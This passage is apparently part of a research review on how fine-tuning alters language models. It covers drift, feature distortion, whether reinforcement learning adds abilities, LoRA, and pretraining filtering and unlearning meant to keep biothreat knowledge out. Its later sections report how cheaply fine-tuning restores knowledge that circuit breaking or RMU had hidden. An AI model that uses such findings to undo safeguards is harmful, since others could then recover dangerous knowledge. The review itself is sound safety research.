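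Most of this rotation happened early in fine-tuning, whereas Luo and colleagues found a long delay. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Rofin and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with the base model, while Luo and colleagues compared two inputs within the same fine-tuned model. If fine-tuning rotates the hidden states for "a b" and "c d" together, the first measure changes and the second does not. The harmfulness probes showed that information can stay readable through a large rotation. The loss of general ability in the models with more rotation suggests that some of the change mattered, though it doesn't show whether the abilities were gone.

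There is some evidence that reinforcement learning preserves more of the base model's internal mechanisms than supervised fine-tuning does. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared the two on scientific questions, using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Reinforcement learning kept more of the model's original circuits intact, but the model learned the new task more slowly. The choice of training settings can also affect such comparisons. Joshi and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning with better-chosen settings matched a reinforcement learning method on the new task with essentially no loss of older abilities. A fair test would compare the two kinds of training at equal progress on the new task, with settings chosen to preserve old abilities in both.

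### The kernel view of fine-tuning

An older theory describes when fine-tuning should leave a model's features alone. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) treat fine-tuning as a small adjustment that simple calculus can approximate. Let f(x; θ) be the model's output on input x with weights θ. Training shows *kernel behavior* if two things hold:

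linearization: f(x; θ_new) − f(x; θ_old) ≈ ∇f(x; θ_old) · (θ_new − θ_old)

fixed features: ∇f(x; θ) ≈ ∇f(x; θ₀) throughout training

Here ∇f is the gradient, which shows how the output would respond to a small change in each weight. One step of plain gradient descent on a training example x′ then changes the output on any other input x by about

−η × (error signal on x′) × K(x, x′), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

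The kernel K measures how similar the pretrained model's gradients are on two inputs. Because K stays fixed, fine-tuning can only combine features that the base model already has.

Malladi and colleagues proved that very wide networks behave like this when the prompt turns the new task into something the pretrained model can already do well. They then tested RoBERTa-base, a model that fills in missing words, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. Eight tasks consistently showed kernel behavior, by thresholds they set by hand. The failures were mostly tasks with awkward prompts. For example, the prompt for sorting questions by type was just a colon. The kernel could also sort news stories by topic, but ordinary fine-tuning on that task did not behave like the kernel. Malladi and colleagues suggest that a very small learning rate would have been enough and that the larger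 rate they chose for its accuracy led to more complicated changes.

The kernel view therefore predicts that features will change when the task or prompt is far from pretraining, or when the learning rate is high. The pretrained model could already produce all of Luo and colleagues' fine-tuning texts, so the theory would predict early suppression with little change in features, which is roughly what happened. However, the linearized model matched the real one only at the bottom level. Luo and colleagues also measured features as hidden states, while the kernel view uses the word for gradients, which can change even when the model still treats two synonyms alike.

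Later work explains why a pull toward the pretrained weights should help. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) bound how far such a pull lets the weights move:

with the pull: distance ≤ C(1 − e^(−λt))/λ

without it: distance ≤ Ct

C depends on the model and on its initial error on the new task. The first bound never exceeds C/λ, while the second keeps growing as training continues. The proof assumes a squared-error loss and simple gradient descent, so it doesn't directly cover Adam. The result still fits Luo and colleagues' observation that the weights settled at a limited distance and the representations were preserved if that distance was small enough.

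### Feature distortion

In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) describe how features can change even at a low learning rate. This happens when a developer adds a new, untrained output layer to a pretrained model and then trains all the layers together.

A small linear model shows the mechanism. Suppose the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂ and pretraining has produced the feature x₁ + x₂. A new output weight of 2 would then be correct for every input. Suppose also that this weight starts at 0 and that x₂ is always 0 in the fine-tuning data.

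| | Feature | Output weight | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train only the output weight | x₁ + x₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Train everything | 1.60x₁ + x₂ | 1.25 | 2 | 1.25 |

Both methods fit the training data. Training everything also changes the feature, but only along x₁, because the data give no gradient along x₂. The output weight then stops at a value that suits the altered part of the feature but is wrong for the rest. A smaller learning rate would slow this process without changing where it ends. Kumar and colleagues proved that, in their linear setting, stopping early doesn't solve the problem either, because the model doesn't work well on both kinds of input at any point during training.

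Image classifiers behaved largely as the theory predicts. On ten datasets that differed from the training data, average accuracy was 59.3% after fine-tuning the whole network, 66.2% after training only the output layer, and 68.9% after training the output layer first and then the whole network. On one dataset, training in this order also changed the features less than a tenth as much as fine-tuning the whole network from the start. In the same dataset, features for unfamiliar images moved almost as far as those for familiar ones (0.0167 compared with 0.0188). This fits the theory less well, because in the linear model features don't move at all in directions missing from the training data.

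A lower learning rate reduces the damage from representational drift but only postpones feature distortion, because the two have different causes. In feature distortion, the untrained output layer sends a consistent error signal into the features, so their movement follows the 1/η law. In Luo and colleagues' experiments on drift, the slow loss comes from noise, so a lower rate means less damage by the time the behavior has changed. An ordinary chat model keeps its pretrained output layer during fine-tuning, so this kind of feature distortion is less likely. It is a greater concern when a developer attaches a new output layer to turn a language model into a classifier, since neither a low learning rate nor a short run is then enough to keep the old features intact.

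## When post-training adds new abilities or knowledge

The thin-wrapper idea also implies that fine-tuning adds few new abilities, which matters when judging an ability that appears only after more training.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The best-known claim that fine-tuning adds little is the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, proposed in *LIMA* (Zhou et al., 2023). It holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can continue a text in the style of a forum quarrel, a news report or a patient expert. On this view, alignment mostly teaches it to write like the expert.

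If fine-tuning mainly draws on capabilities the model gained in pretraining, a few examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues collected 1,000 varied prompts with responses that all followed the style of a helpful assistant, and training on them produced a strong instruction-following model. Other researchers have supported the hypothesis by training less than 1% as many parameters as the model has, or by getting a base model to follow instructions with only a well-designed prompt.

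An assistant's style can make wrong answers look right. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on increasing numbers of examples and sorted their mistakes by type. After 100 examples, the models made far fewer style and formatting errors, and someone skimming the replies could have thought they had learned the task, but the answers to the math and multi-step questions were still wrong. Reasoning kept improving with more data, which Raghavendra and colleagues take as a sign that models don't learn their capabilities entirely in pretraining. They also allow that the extra examples may have taught the models to apply an ability they already had.

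*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tried to isolate the superficial part of alignment by training only a model's output layer. This made answers more structured, for example by starting them with "To find", and sometimes more accurate, but the model still didn't perform well on reasoning tasks such as GSM8K.

### Measuring the hypothesis in bits

Much of this disagreement comes from the vagueness of words such as "knowledge" and "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a length. Let T be a task, δ a target score and θ a model's weights. The complexity of the task given the model is

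C(T_δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T

The hypothesis is then that many tasks need only a short program if it can use a pretrained model, but would need a very long one otherwise. The program can contain compressed training examples, a set of added weights or a prompt, so the different kinds of evidence for the hypothesis can be compared by program length.

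The programs can be very short. The pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K, but a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3's score to 72.2%. That is too little information to teach a model arithmetic, so this is good evidence that the model already had most of the skill.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared pretrained and post-trained versions of the same models. The pretrained OLMo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score, while the post-trained version hardly improved with programs longer than 10,000 bits. They conclude that post-training makes existing ability much easier to reach.

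However, the best scores also rose. On GSM8K, the best program for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, scored 58.4% with the pretrained weights and 82.8% with the post-trained ones. Post-training may have added the ability behind this gain, or a better program might have reached the same score with the pretrained weights. The method can't distinguish these possibilities, because nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, and a program that works gives only an upper bound on it. Both models' post-training data also included the GSM8K training problems.

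### What repeated attempts measure

Researchers disagree most sharply about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check scores each answer to a math or coding problem. This training clearly raises scores, but it may do so either by teaching models to solve problems they couldn't solve before or by making them more likely to find solutions they could already produce.

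The usual test gives each model many attempts and counts a problem as solved if any of them succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 28% in 16 attempts, 73% in 64 and 99.4% in 256. A model that fails a problem on almost every attempt can therefore still have the ability to solve it.

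Training can raise a model's score on the first attempt and lower it over many attempts. In this invented example, the test has two problems:

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found much the same pattern in real models. They tested Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on math, coding and visual problems, before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva math problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In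 one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

The test can detect new abilities. Yue and colleagues also ran it on a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled by training a Qwen model on reasoning written by the much larger R1. The distilled model stayed well above its base model at every k, so the lack of a similar gain from reinforcement learning isn't simply a failure of the test.

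They also argue that the base models could already have produced the trained models' solutions. Their measure is perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. On two competition problems, the trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model. But perplexity averages over every token, so it can be low even when a few decisive tokens are very unlikely. Suppose that in a 1,000-token solution, the base model gives three key tokens a probability of 1 in 1,000 each. Those tokens raise the perplexity by only about 2%, yet the base model would produce all three only once in a billion attempts.

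Researchers have recently begun to look for such tokens. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) compares several explanations of the gain by intervening on one base model as it works on hard competition problems. According to its subtitle, the gain comes from "a few decisions the base model would not make".

On easier problems, models do seem able to produce the solutions before reinforcement learning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterward. The base model solved an average of 23.5% of them with one random attempt at each, and all 29 within 64 attempts.

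### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A model with hundreds of attempts can also get some answers right by luck. Answers in the AIME competition, which Yue and colleagues used, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of getting a problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore proposes CoT-pass@k, which counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and concludes that reinforcement learning does encourage correct reasoning.

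Lucky guessing probably doesn't explain all of Yue and colleagues' result. They read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it solved, where its success rate was below 5%. On GSM8K, 24 of 25 problems had at least one solution with correct reasoning, and on AIME, 5 of 6 did, leaving out one unclear case. Coding problems showed the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance. Still, six AIME problems are too few to show how much guessing inflates the curves.

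### Tasks the base model never solves

On truly new tasks, ordinary reinforcement learning has the same problem as it did with the password-locked math models: the model almost never succeeds by chance. GRPO, a widely used method, has the model write a group of answers to each problem and learns from the differences in their rewards. With 16 answers per problem, a model with a 2% success rate gets at least one success on 28% of problems, but a model with a 0.01% success rate gets one on only 0.16%. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a formal proof that methods of this kind can't make progress when the base model never produces a correct answer.

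*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) got around this by giving partial credit. The team invented programming puzzles based on *Manufactoria*, a 2010 Flash game about sorting robots, and wrote them in a syntax that no model could have seen in pretraining. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved none of 100 test puzzles from one family, with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary training, which rewards only complete solutions, didn't help.

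The researchers then rewarded the model according to the share of test cases each program passed. The model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, but this was enough for training on complete solutions to continue. Little seemed to change for about 450 more steps. Then the success rate shot up, and the final model solved every test puzzle.

Repeated sampling can miss an ability the model already has, but a hidden ability is much less likely here because the syntax is new, so nothing in pretraining could have taught the model to write these programs directly. Still, training started with a model that had already been instruction-tuned and presumably knew a lot about programming in general.

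In a separate set of tasks on simulating bouncing balls, trained models could handle harder versions and combinations of what they had practiced, but they did worst on problems that needed a different kind of solution. *OMEGA* (2025) found the same weakness in math, where accuracy on problems that needed a new strategy stayed near zero in most settings even after reinforcement learning.

### Combining known skills

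A new ability might also come from combining old ones. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, first taught a model a set of functions that transform strings. In an invented example, f might repeat the last letter and g might reverse the string:

f(cat) = catt, g(catt) = ttac, so g(f(cat)) = ttac

A model that knows two functions, f and g, can't necessarily apply one after the other. Reinforcement learning taught one model to handle combinations it had never seen, including chains of more than two functions, a length it hadn't practiced. The skill also carried over to a different task whose basic operations the model already knew. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results.

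Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition. The model learned f and g in earlier training, but g(f(x)) is a different mapping from either, so it is a separate capability under Jain and colleagues' definition. The transfer to another task also suggests that the model learned something general about chaining operations, beyond a few new pairs.

Practice on combinations also helped in other experiments. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined math problems so that each one required the answer to the one before. Training on two-part problems raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three-part problems to 73.7%, compared with 46.4% after ordinary reinforcement learning. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used a game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The models could use more numbers than in training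 and build expressions of unfamiliar shapes, but they kept struggling with some lopsided ones.

Training on each skill separately is much less effective than training on tasks that combine them. In *OMEGA*, models that had mastered two math skills separately almost always failed on problems that required both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks improves the individual skills more than training on individual skills improves performance on the combined tasks.

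The main disagreement is about whether reinforcement learning can teach chaining from scratch. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had seen two-part examples in supervised training learned to solve problems with three to five parts, but models without such examples didn't improve at all. The paper acknowledges that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result. The conflict may arise because a model with no practice at chaining would rarely solve a three-part problem by chance, so it would get few rewards to learn from.

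### Where the dispute stands

Both sides could be right about the tasks they tested. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) varied pretraining and reinforcement learning under controlled conditions. Reinforcement learning improved pass@128 only when pretraining had covered the task thinly and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do. It brought no gain on tasks the base model already solved. This fits the conflicting results, since Yue and colleagues mostly used standard math and coding problems, while Sun and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues invented new ones.

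More recent results mostly show that the outcome depends on the training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on problems in a good order can take a model beyond its base model's limits. Longer runs may also help. Sun and colleagues cite ProRL, a method that improved performance on puzzles the base model did badly on. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, short training mainly taught the answer format, but another 2,000 steps raised accuracy under lenient scoring from 30.0% to 40.8%. The gain is modest and, without pass@k curves for the longer run, could still come from solutions the base model occasionally found.

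The evidence that post-training adds new abilities is stronger for agents that use tools. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) varied how many attempts and steps an agent was allowed. The trained agent's lead over the base model grew with more attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found. The paper concludes that training expanded what the agent could do, though it traces the gain to heavier use of strategies the base model already had. A small change in how often an agent chooses a good strategy can add up over many steps, so the lead can grow without any new strategy.

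The studies by Yue and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues used models that are small by current standards, and it is unclear how far their results apply to the much larger training runs behind the strongest models.

### Teaching a model new facts

Facts are easier to interpret than skills, because a model can't work out an arbitrary code by reasoning. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to match biomedical terms with their official codes. For example, the code for ataxia, a loss of coordination, is HP:0001251 in the Human Phenotype Ontology. They called a fact latent if the original model produced the right code in at least one of 50 random samples.

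The model knew 2.8% of 800 codes from this ontology at the start and 71.9% after 20 passes through the training data. It learned nearly all the latent facts, in about 3 passes on average. It also learned most of the others (69.7% by one of the study's figures and 60% by another), but these took about 11 passes. Fifty samples can miss a fact that the model produces 2% of the time, so some of these may have been latent too, though it is hard to believe that most were. Each pass included five wordings of every fact, so 11 passes means about 55 repetitions, which looks much more like learning new facts than recovering latent ones.

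This also shows a limit of measuring adaptation in bits. Specifying one of the ontology's 18,961 codes takes about 14 bits, so 800 codes would fit into roughly 1.4 kilobytes. A program of a few kilobytes could therefore hold hundreds of new facts, even though it is far too small to teach a model arithmetic.

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi then trained the model on 400 codes from a second collection, the Gene Ontology, and tested it on others they had held back. Of the 379 held-back codes that the model had got wrong at the start, it got 22 (5.8%) right at some point. Almost all of these were latent facts. As with Zheng and colleagues' invented people, the gain must come from what the model already knew.

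The training also disrupted old knowledge. Of the 43 Gene Ontology codes that the model knew at the start, it got 24 wrong at least once during training. Codes in the training data had an estimated 90% lower risk of a first error at any given time than codes outside it. Latent knowledge of a code, measured by sampling, did not clearly reduce this risk.

"At least once" is a strict standard. A model with a 4% chance of missing a fact at each of the 20 checks would miss it at least once 56% of the time (1 − 0.96²⁰), the same proportion as 24 out of 43. The result therefore doesn't show that the model permanently lost half of what it knew. The researchers also didn't check whether it could still produce the missing codes in repeated samples.

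Experiments by Gong and colleagues and by Palit and colleagues suggest that much of the damage from training on unfamiliar facts is suppression, which examples in the prompt or further training can partly reverse. Teaching a model new facts may therefore hide some old ones without erasing them.

### Low-rank and full fine-tuning

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi didn't change the original weights directly. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix W₀ and trains two small matrices, B and A, to add to it:

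W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here r is the rank, which limits how many independent directions the update can have, and α scales the update. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8%.

The biomedical codes show that even an update this small can hold new knowledge, so a small number of trained parameters is poor evidence that fine-tuning added nothing.

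LoRA and full fine-tuning also change the weights in different ways. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared matrices before and after training using singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into directions ranked by how strongly it acts along them. Full fine-tuning made small adjustments to the strongest existing directions. LoRA often added strong new ones, which the researchers call *intruder dimensions*. A direction y in the tuned matrix is an intruder if

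cos(y, xᵢ) < ε for every direction xᵢ in the original matrix

where ε is a chosen threshold. In Llama 2 7B, they found intruders at ranks up to at least 256, but none at rank 2,048 in a model trained on math. *MultiLoRA* (2023) had already reported that LoRA updates depend on a few dominant directions, while full fine-tuning spreads its changes more evenly.

Shuttleworth and colleagues tested whether the intruders cause forgetting by weakening the strongest one in each matrix. In a Llama 2 model trained on math, reducing these intruders to 30% of their strength undid a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening original directions of similar strength made forgetting worse. Part of what the model seemed to have forgotten was therefore still in the weights, and a few added directions were interfering with it, much as a wrapper would.

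LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning, even when both learn the new task equally well. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), a survey, also reports that LoRA shifts a model's token probabilities less. But Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA could forget more at high learning rates. It also did worse than full fine-tuning when they trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on six tasks in a row, because each task added its own intruder dimensions. A judge therefore needs to know how many rounds of LoRA a model has been through, and at what learning rate.

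### When the wrapper description fails

The wrapper description can fail because training adds something new or because it changes or destroys something old. A model that learns a new skill may keep all its old ones, so most of the conditions in this table don't show that any hidden ability is gone.

| Condition | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated training on facts the model never learned | Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's codes; the invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger taught their model | Strong, because the model couldn't have worked out these facts |
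| Reinforcement learning on an unfamiliar task, with partial credit | Sun and colleagues' puzzles, from 0% to 100% | Strong for one family of puzzles; much weaker for problems that need a new strategy |
| Training on a stronger model's reasoning | Yue and colleagues' distilled model, ahead of its base model at every k | Moderate, because the comparison covers one distilled model |
| Reinforcement learning on combinations of known skills | Yuan and colleagues' string functions; *Composition-RL* | Moderate, with conflicting results on whether the model needs examples first |
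| Reinforcement learning for agents that use tools | A growing lead over the base model with more attempts | Moderate to weak, because the agent mostly reused existing strategies |
| Longer reinforcement learning on familiar math | A gain of 10.8 points after 2,000 more steps | Weak, because the base model may already have found these solutions occasionally |
| Supervised training that is very long or uses a high learning rate | Jain and colleagues' counting models; Luo and colleagues' work on drift | Strong in small models, limited in large ones |

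## Keeping knowledge out or removing it for good

Ordinary fine-tuning rarely removes what a model learned in pretraining. A developer who wants the knowledge gone can instead keep it out of the pretraining data, or train a replacement model that never receives it. Both approaches also produce large models that really lack the knowledge. Investigators can compare these with models that only seem to lack it, which they have mostly been unable to do.

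### What a model without the knowledge looks like

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models that learned almost no medicine. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because testing dangerous knowledge itself would require much larger models. They used a small classifier to mark medical tokens in a collection of educational web pages, then pretrained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The strictest version replaced every marked token with a placeholder. A milder version let the model see these tokens but didn't train it to predict them.

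After some training in answering questions, the largest filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams. When answering in their own words, they didn't evade the questions but gave strange answers. One answer called bone cysts "a type of bacteria" and then got stuck repeating the last word. Another was coherent but wrong, linking dry lips to cancer and heart disease. The models could use medical words from the question, but almost never correctly.

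A linear probe could still distinguish medical tokens from other tokens in these filtered models almost as well as in an unfiltered model, though it was worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A probe that detects a forbidden topic is therefore not evidence that the model contains any knowledge about it.

A model can learn to refuse questions about a subject that was filtered out of its training data. After brief refusal training, models trained on data with medical tokens removed refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and they still answered ordinary requests. Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered models had learned to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones.

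### Absent, hidden or costly to learn

Knowledge is *absent* if the weights don't carry it, and *hidden* if they do but the outputs don't show it. It is *costly to learn* if a model needs an unusual amount of training to acquire it. Comparing the model with a never-trained control, such as the story model that had never seen a plot twist, helps to separate these outcomes:

relative cost = training the model needs to reach a target / training the control needs to reach it

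A relative cost well below 1 is evidence of hidden knowledge, while absent knowledge should give a value near 1. A value well above 1 shows that the knowledge is hard to learn, but it doesn't rule out hidden knowledge, as Luo and colleagues' relearning results showed.

The result also depends on how thoroughly the subject was removed from the control model's training data. Rathi and Radford applied RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles hidden states, to unfiltered models. They then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they predicted such papers as well as the original did. At the largest size, the RMU model needed a thirteenth as many tokens as the model trained with medical tokens removed, even though it started out predicting the papers much worse. It needed about two-thirds as many as a model trained with only whole medical documents removed. That model was probably a weaker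 control, because it could have learned some medicine from sentences scattered through documents on other subjects.

### Filtering in a larger model

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering in models with 6.9 billion parameters. They wanted to keep out knowledge related to biological threats, which they measured with the biology questions from WMDP. They compiled a list of 6,178 terms from research papers on these subjects and flagged any document that contained at least two.

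The strong filter dropped every document flagged by the term list, about 8% of the main pretraining data and 9% of a smaller set for the final stage. The weak filter did the same to the main data but used a classifier to review the flagged documents in the smaller set, and dropped only 5% of that set. On a labeled test set, the term list caught 98% of the relevant documents, along with many harmless ones. Every model was trained on 550 billion tokens, and even the most elaborate filtering added less than 1% to the computation.

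| Model | Threat-related questions, multiple choice | Threat-related questions, cloze | MMLU | Average of four general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

The cloze format compares the probabilities the model assigns to each of the four answers, without showing it the options together. Both filtered models scored at about chance in this format, but well above chance on multiple choice.

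Clues in the answer options may explain some of that difference. In the original WMDP biology set, always picking the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, but weaker clues may remain. Knowledge of ordinary biology may also help.

This complicates the correction for guessing in recovery rates. With a floor of 25%, the strongly filtered model would appear to have 58% of the unfiltered model's knowledge, because it scores 10.4 points above the floor and the unfiltered model scores 18.0 points above it. The filtered model's score is a better estimate of what a model can score without the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues have published their models, so other researchers can use them as controls.

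### How well filtering withstands fine-tuning

The clearest evidence that the filtered models lack the knowledge comes from fine-tuning on text unrelated to biology. After O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on Wikipedia articles, the filtered models did no better on the threat-related questions. Unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts the hidden states for harmful text, soon regained their ability to answer. General articles could hardly have taught them the answers, so circuit breaking must have left the knowledge in the weights.

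Fine-tuning on relevant papers can teach filtered models the missing knowledge, but the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of it on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the post-training safeguards withstood. O'Brien and colleagues admit that this is not much training in absolute terms, because anyone able to run 100 steps could easily run several thousand more.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing cost of one such run at about $50. That assumes the attacker already has suitable data, which may be harder to get than the computing. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

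Maiwald and colleagues' own experiments show that knowledge missing from a model can still be cheap to add. They pretrained models on protein sequences, with and without viral sequences. Leaving out the viral sequences made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and barely affected their predictions for other proteins. Training on the missing sequences then restored the lost performance for less than $80 of computing time, even in the largest model, with 3 billion parameters.

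Recovery took more compute in larger models. But the ranges for the number of tokens needed at 650 million and 3 billion parameters overlap, so the whole increase between those sizes could come from the larger model using more compute per token. Maiwald and colleagues also trained each model only once, which makes small differences between sizes weak evidence.

Filtering has a larger effect on bigger models before any fine-tuning. An unfiltered model could match the medical predictions of Rathi and Radford's largest token-filtered model with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with one thirtieth for document filtering. These numbers measure how much the models failed to learn in pretraining, not how hard it would be to teach them afterward.

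### What filtering can't prevent

A model that lacks certain knowledge can still use it when it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning together with an abstract in the prompt. When a search tool supplies the text, the added danger may be limited, since the user could have read it without the model.

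Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behavior. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models pretrained without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate after safety training. They suspect that a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or comply with a bad request, whereas specific scientific facts come from a small share of the documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviors.

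O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the model falsehoods. They had another model rewrite the threat-related papers with errors and added the results to the final stage of pretraining. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that text that merely sounds like biology helped the models exploit clues in the questions.

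### Training against a domain during pretraining

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) uses the documents that filtering removes to train against a domain. It calls this "suppression", meaning that the training makes the domain harder to learn, not that it hides what a model already knows.

Their test case was medicine. A classifier ranked web documents by medical content, and they removed the highest-ranked ones, which made up 20% of the tokens. They pretrained on the rest, but after every 50 steps they added one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents, to make the model worse at predicting that text. The extra steps increased compute by about 2%.

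Glarou and Jaggi then fine-tuned each model on medical research papers from PubMed and counted the tokens it needed to match an unfiltered model at predicting unseen papers. The table gives this number in millions. The figure in parentheses is the change in loss on general text before fine-tuning, relative to the unfiltered model, and lower is better.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER |
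|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 (−0.03) | 0.16 (+0.02) | 0.17 (+0.03) | 0.39 (+0.02) |
| 224 million | 0.12 (−0.02) | 0.18 (+0.03) | 0.17 (+0.04) | 0.47 (+0.03) |
| 521 million | 0.12 (−0.02) | 0.18 (+0.03) | 0.16 (+0.04) | 1.58 (+0.04) |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 (−0.02) | 0.23 (+0.06) | 0.15 (+0.06) | 2.09 (+0.01) |

At the largest size, DETER needed about 20 times as much fine-tuning as document filtering and barely hurt performance on general text. It did more damage to biology, the closest subject meant to be kept. Loss on biology questions rose by 0.59, compared with 0.44 for document filtering and more than 1 for both token filtering and RMU.

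The token counts are averages over three fine-tuning seeds, but Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once. They also used weaker suppression and heavier token filtering at the largest size, so the table doesn't show the effect of size alone.

RMU looks better here than in Rathi and Radford's experiments because Glarou and Jaggi applied it to a filtered model, which had little medical knowledge left to hide. Before fine-tuning, the largest RMU model was worse at medical questions than the largest DETER model, but it needed only about a fourteenth as many tokens as the DETER model to catch up with the unfiltered model. A low score before fine-tuning is therefore a poor guide to how long a safeguard will last.

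If the document-filtered model is used as the never-trained control, DETER's relative cost is about 20. This is evidence that the domain is hard for the model to learn rather than that removal was more complete, because removal can at most reduce a model's knowledge to zero. The filtered model may, however, have kept a little medical knowledge that DETER removed. Glarou and Jaggi leave open whether leftover knowledge or the organization of the model's representations explains the difference.

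The amounts of text are also tiny. The document-filtered model caught up after 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. That is too little to teach much medicine but probably enough to teach the vocabulary and layout of a research paper, and the unfiltered model had no such practice before the comparison. The test may therefore partly measure how quickly a model picks up a style. On medical questions, DETER's advantage was smaller, and by the end of fine-tuning the two largest DETER models did no worse than the token-filtered ones.

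### Training a copy on an unlearned model's outputs

A developer who already has a trained model may not want to start again with filtered data. Lee and colleagues, whose bilingual model quickly relearned Korean after imitating a model that had never seen Korean, propose unlearning followed by distillation. They first apply an ordinary unlearning method, then train a new, randomly initialized network to match the unlearned model's output probabilities.

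A copy trained only on the old model's outputs need not acquire its hidden knowledge. If the old model still has knowledge of Korean in its weights but its outputs no longer depend on that knowledge, training on those outputs won't teach the copy Korean. The same is true of the facts in Reisizadeh and colleagues' theorem, which never reach the output.

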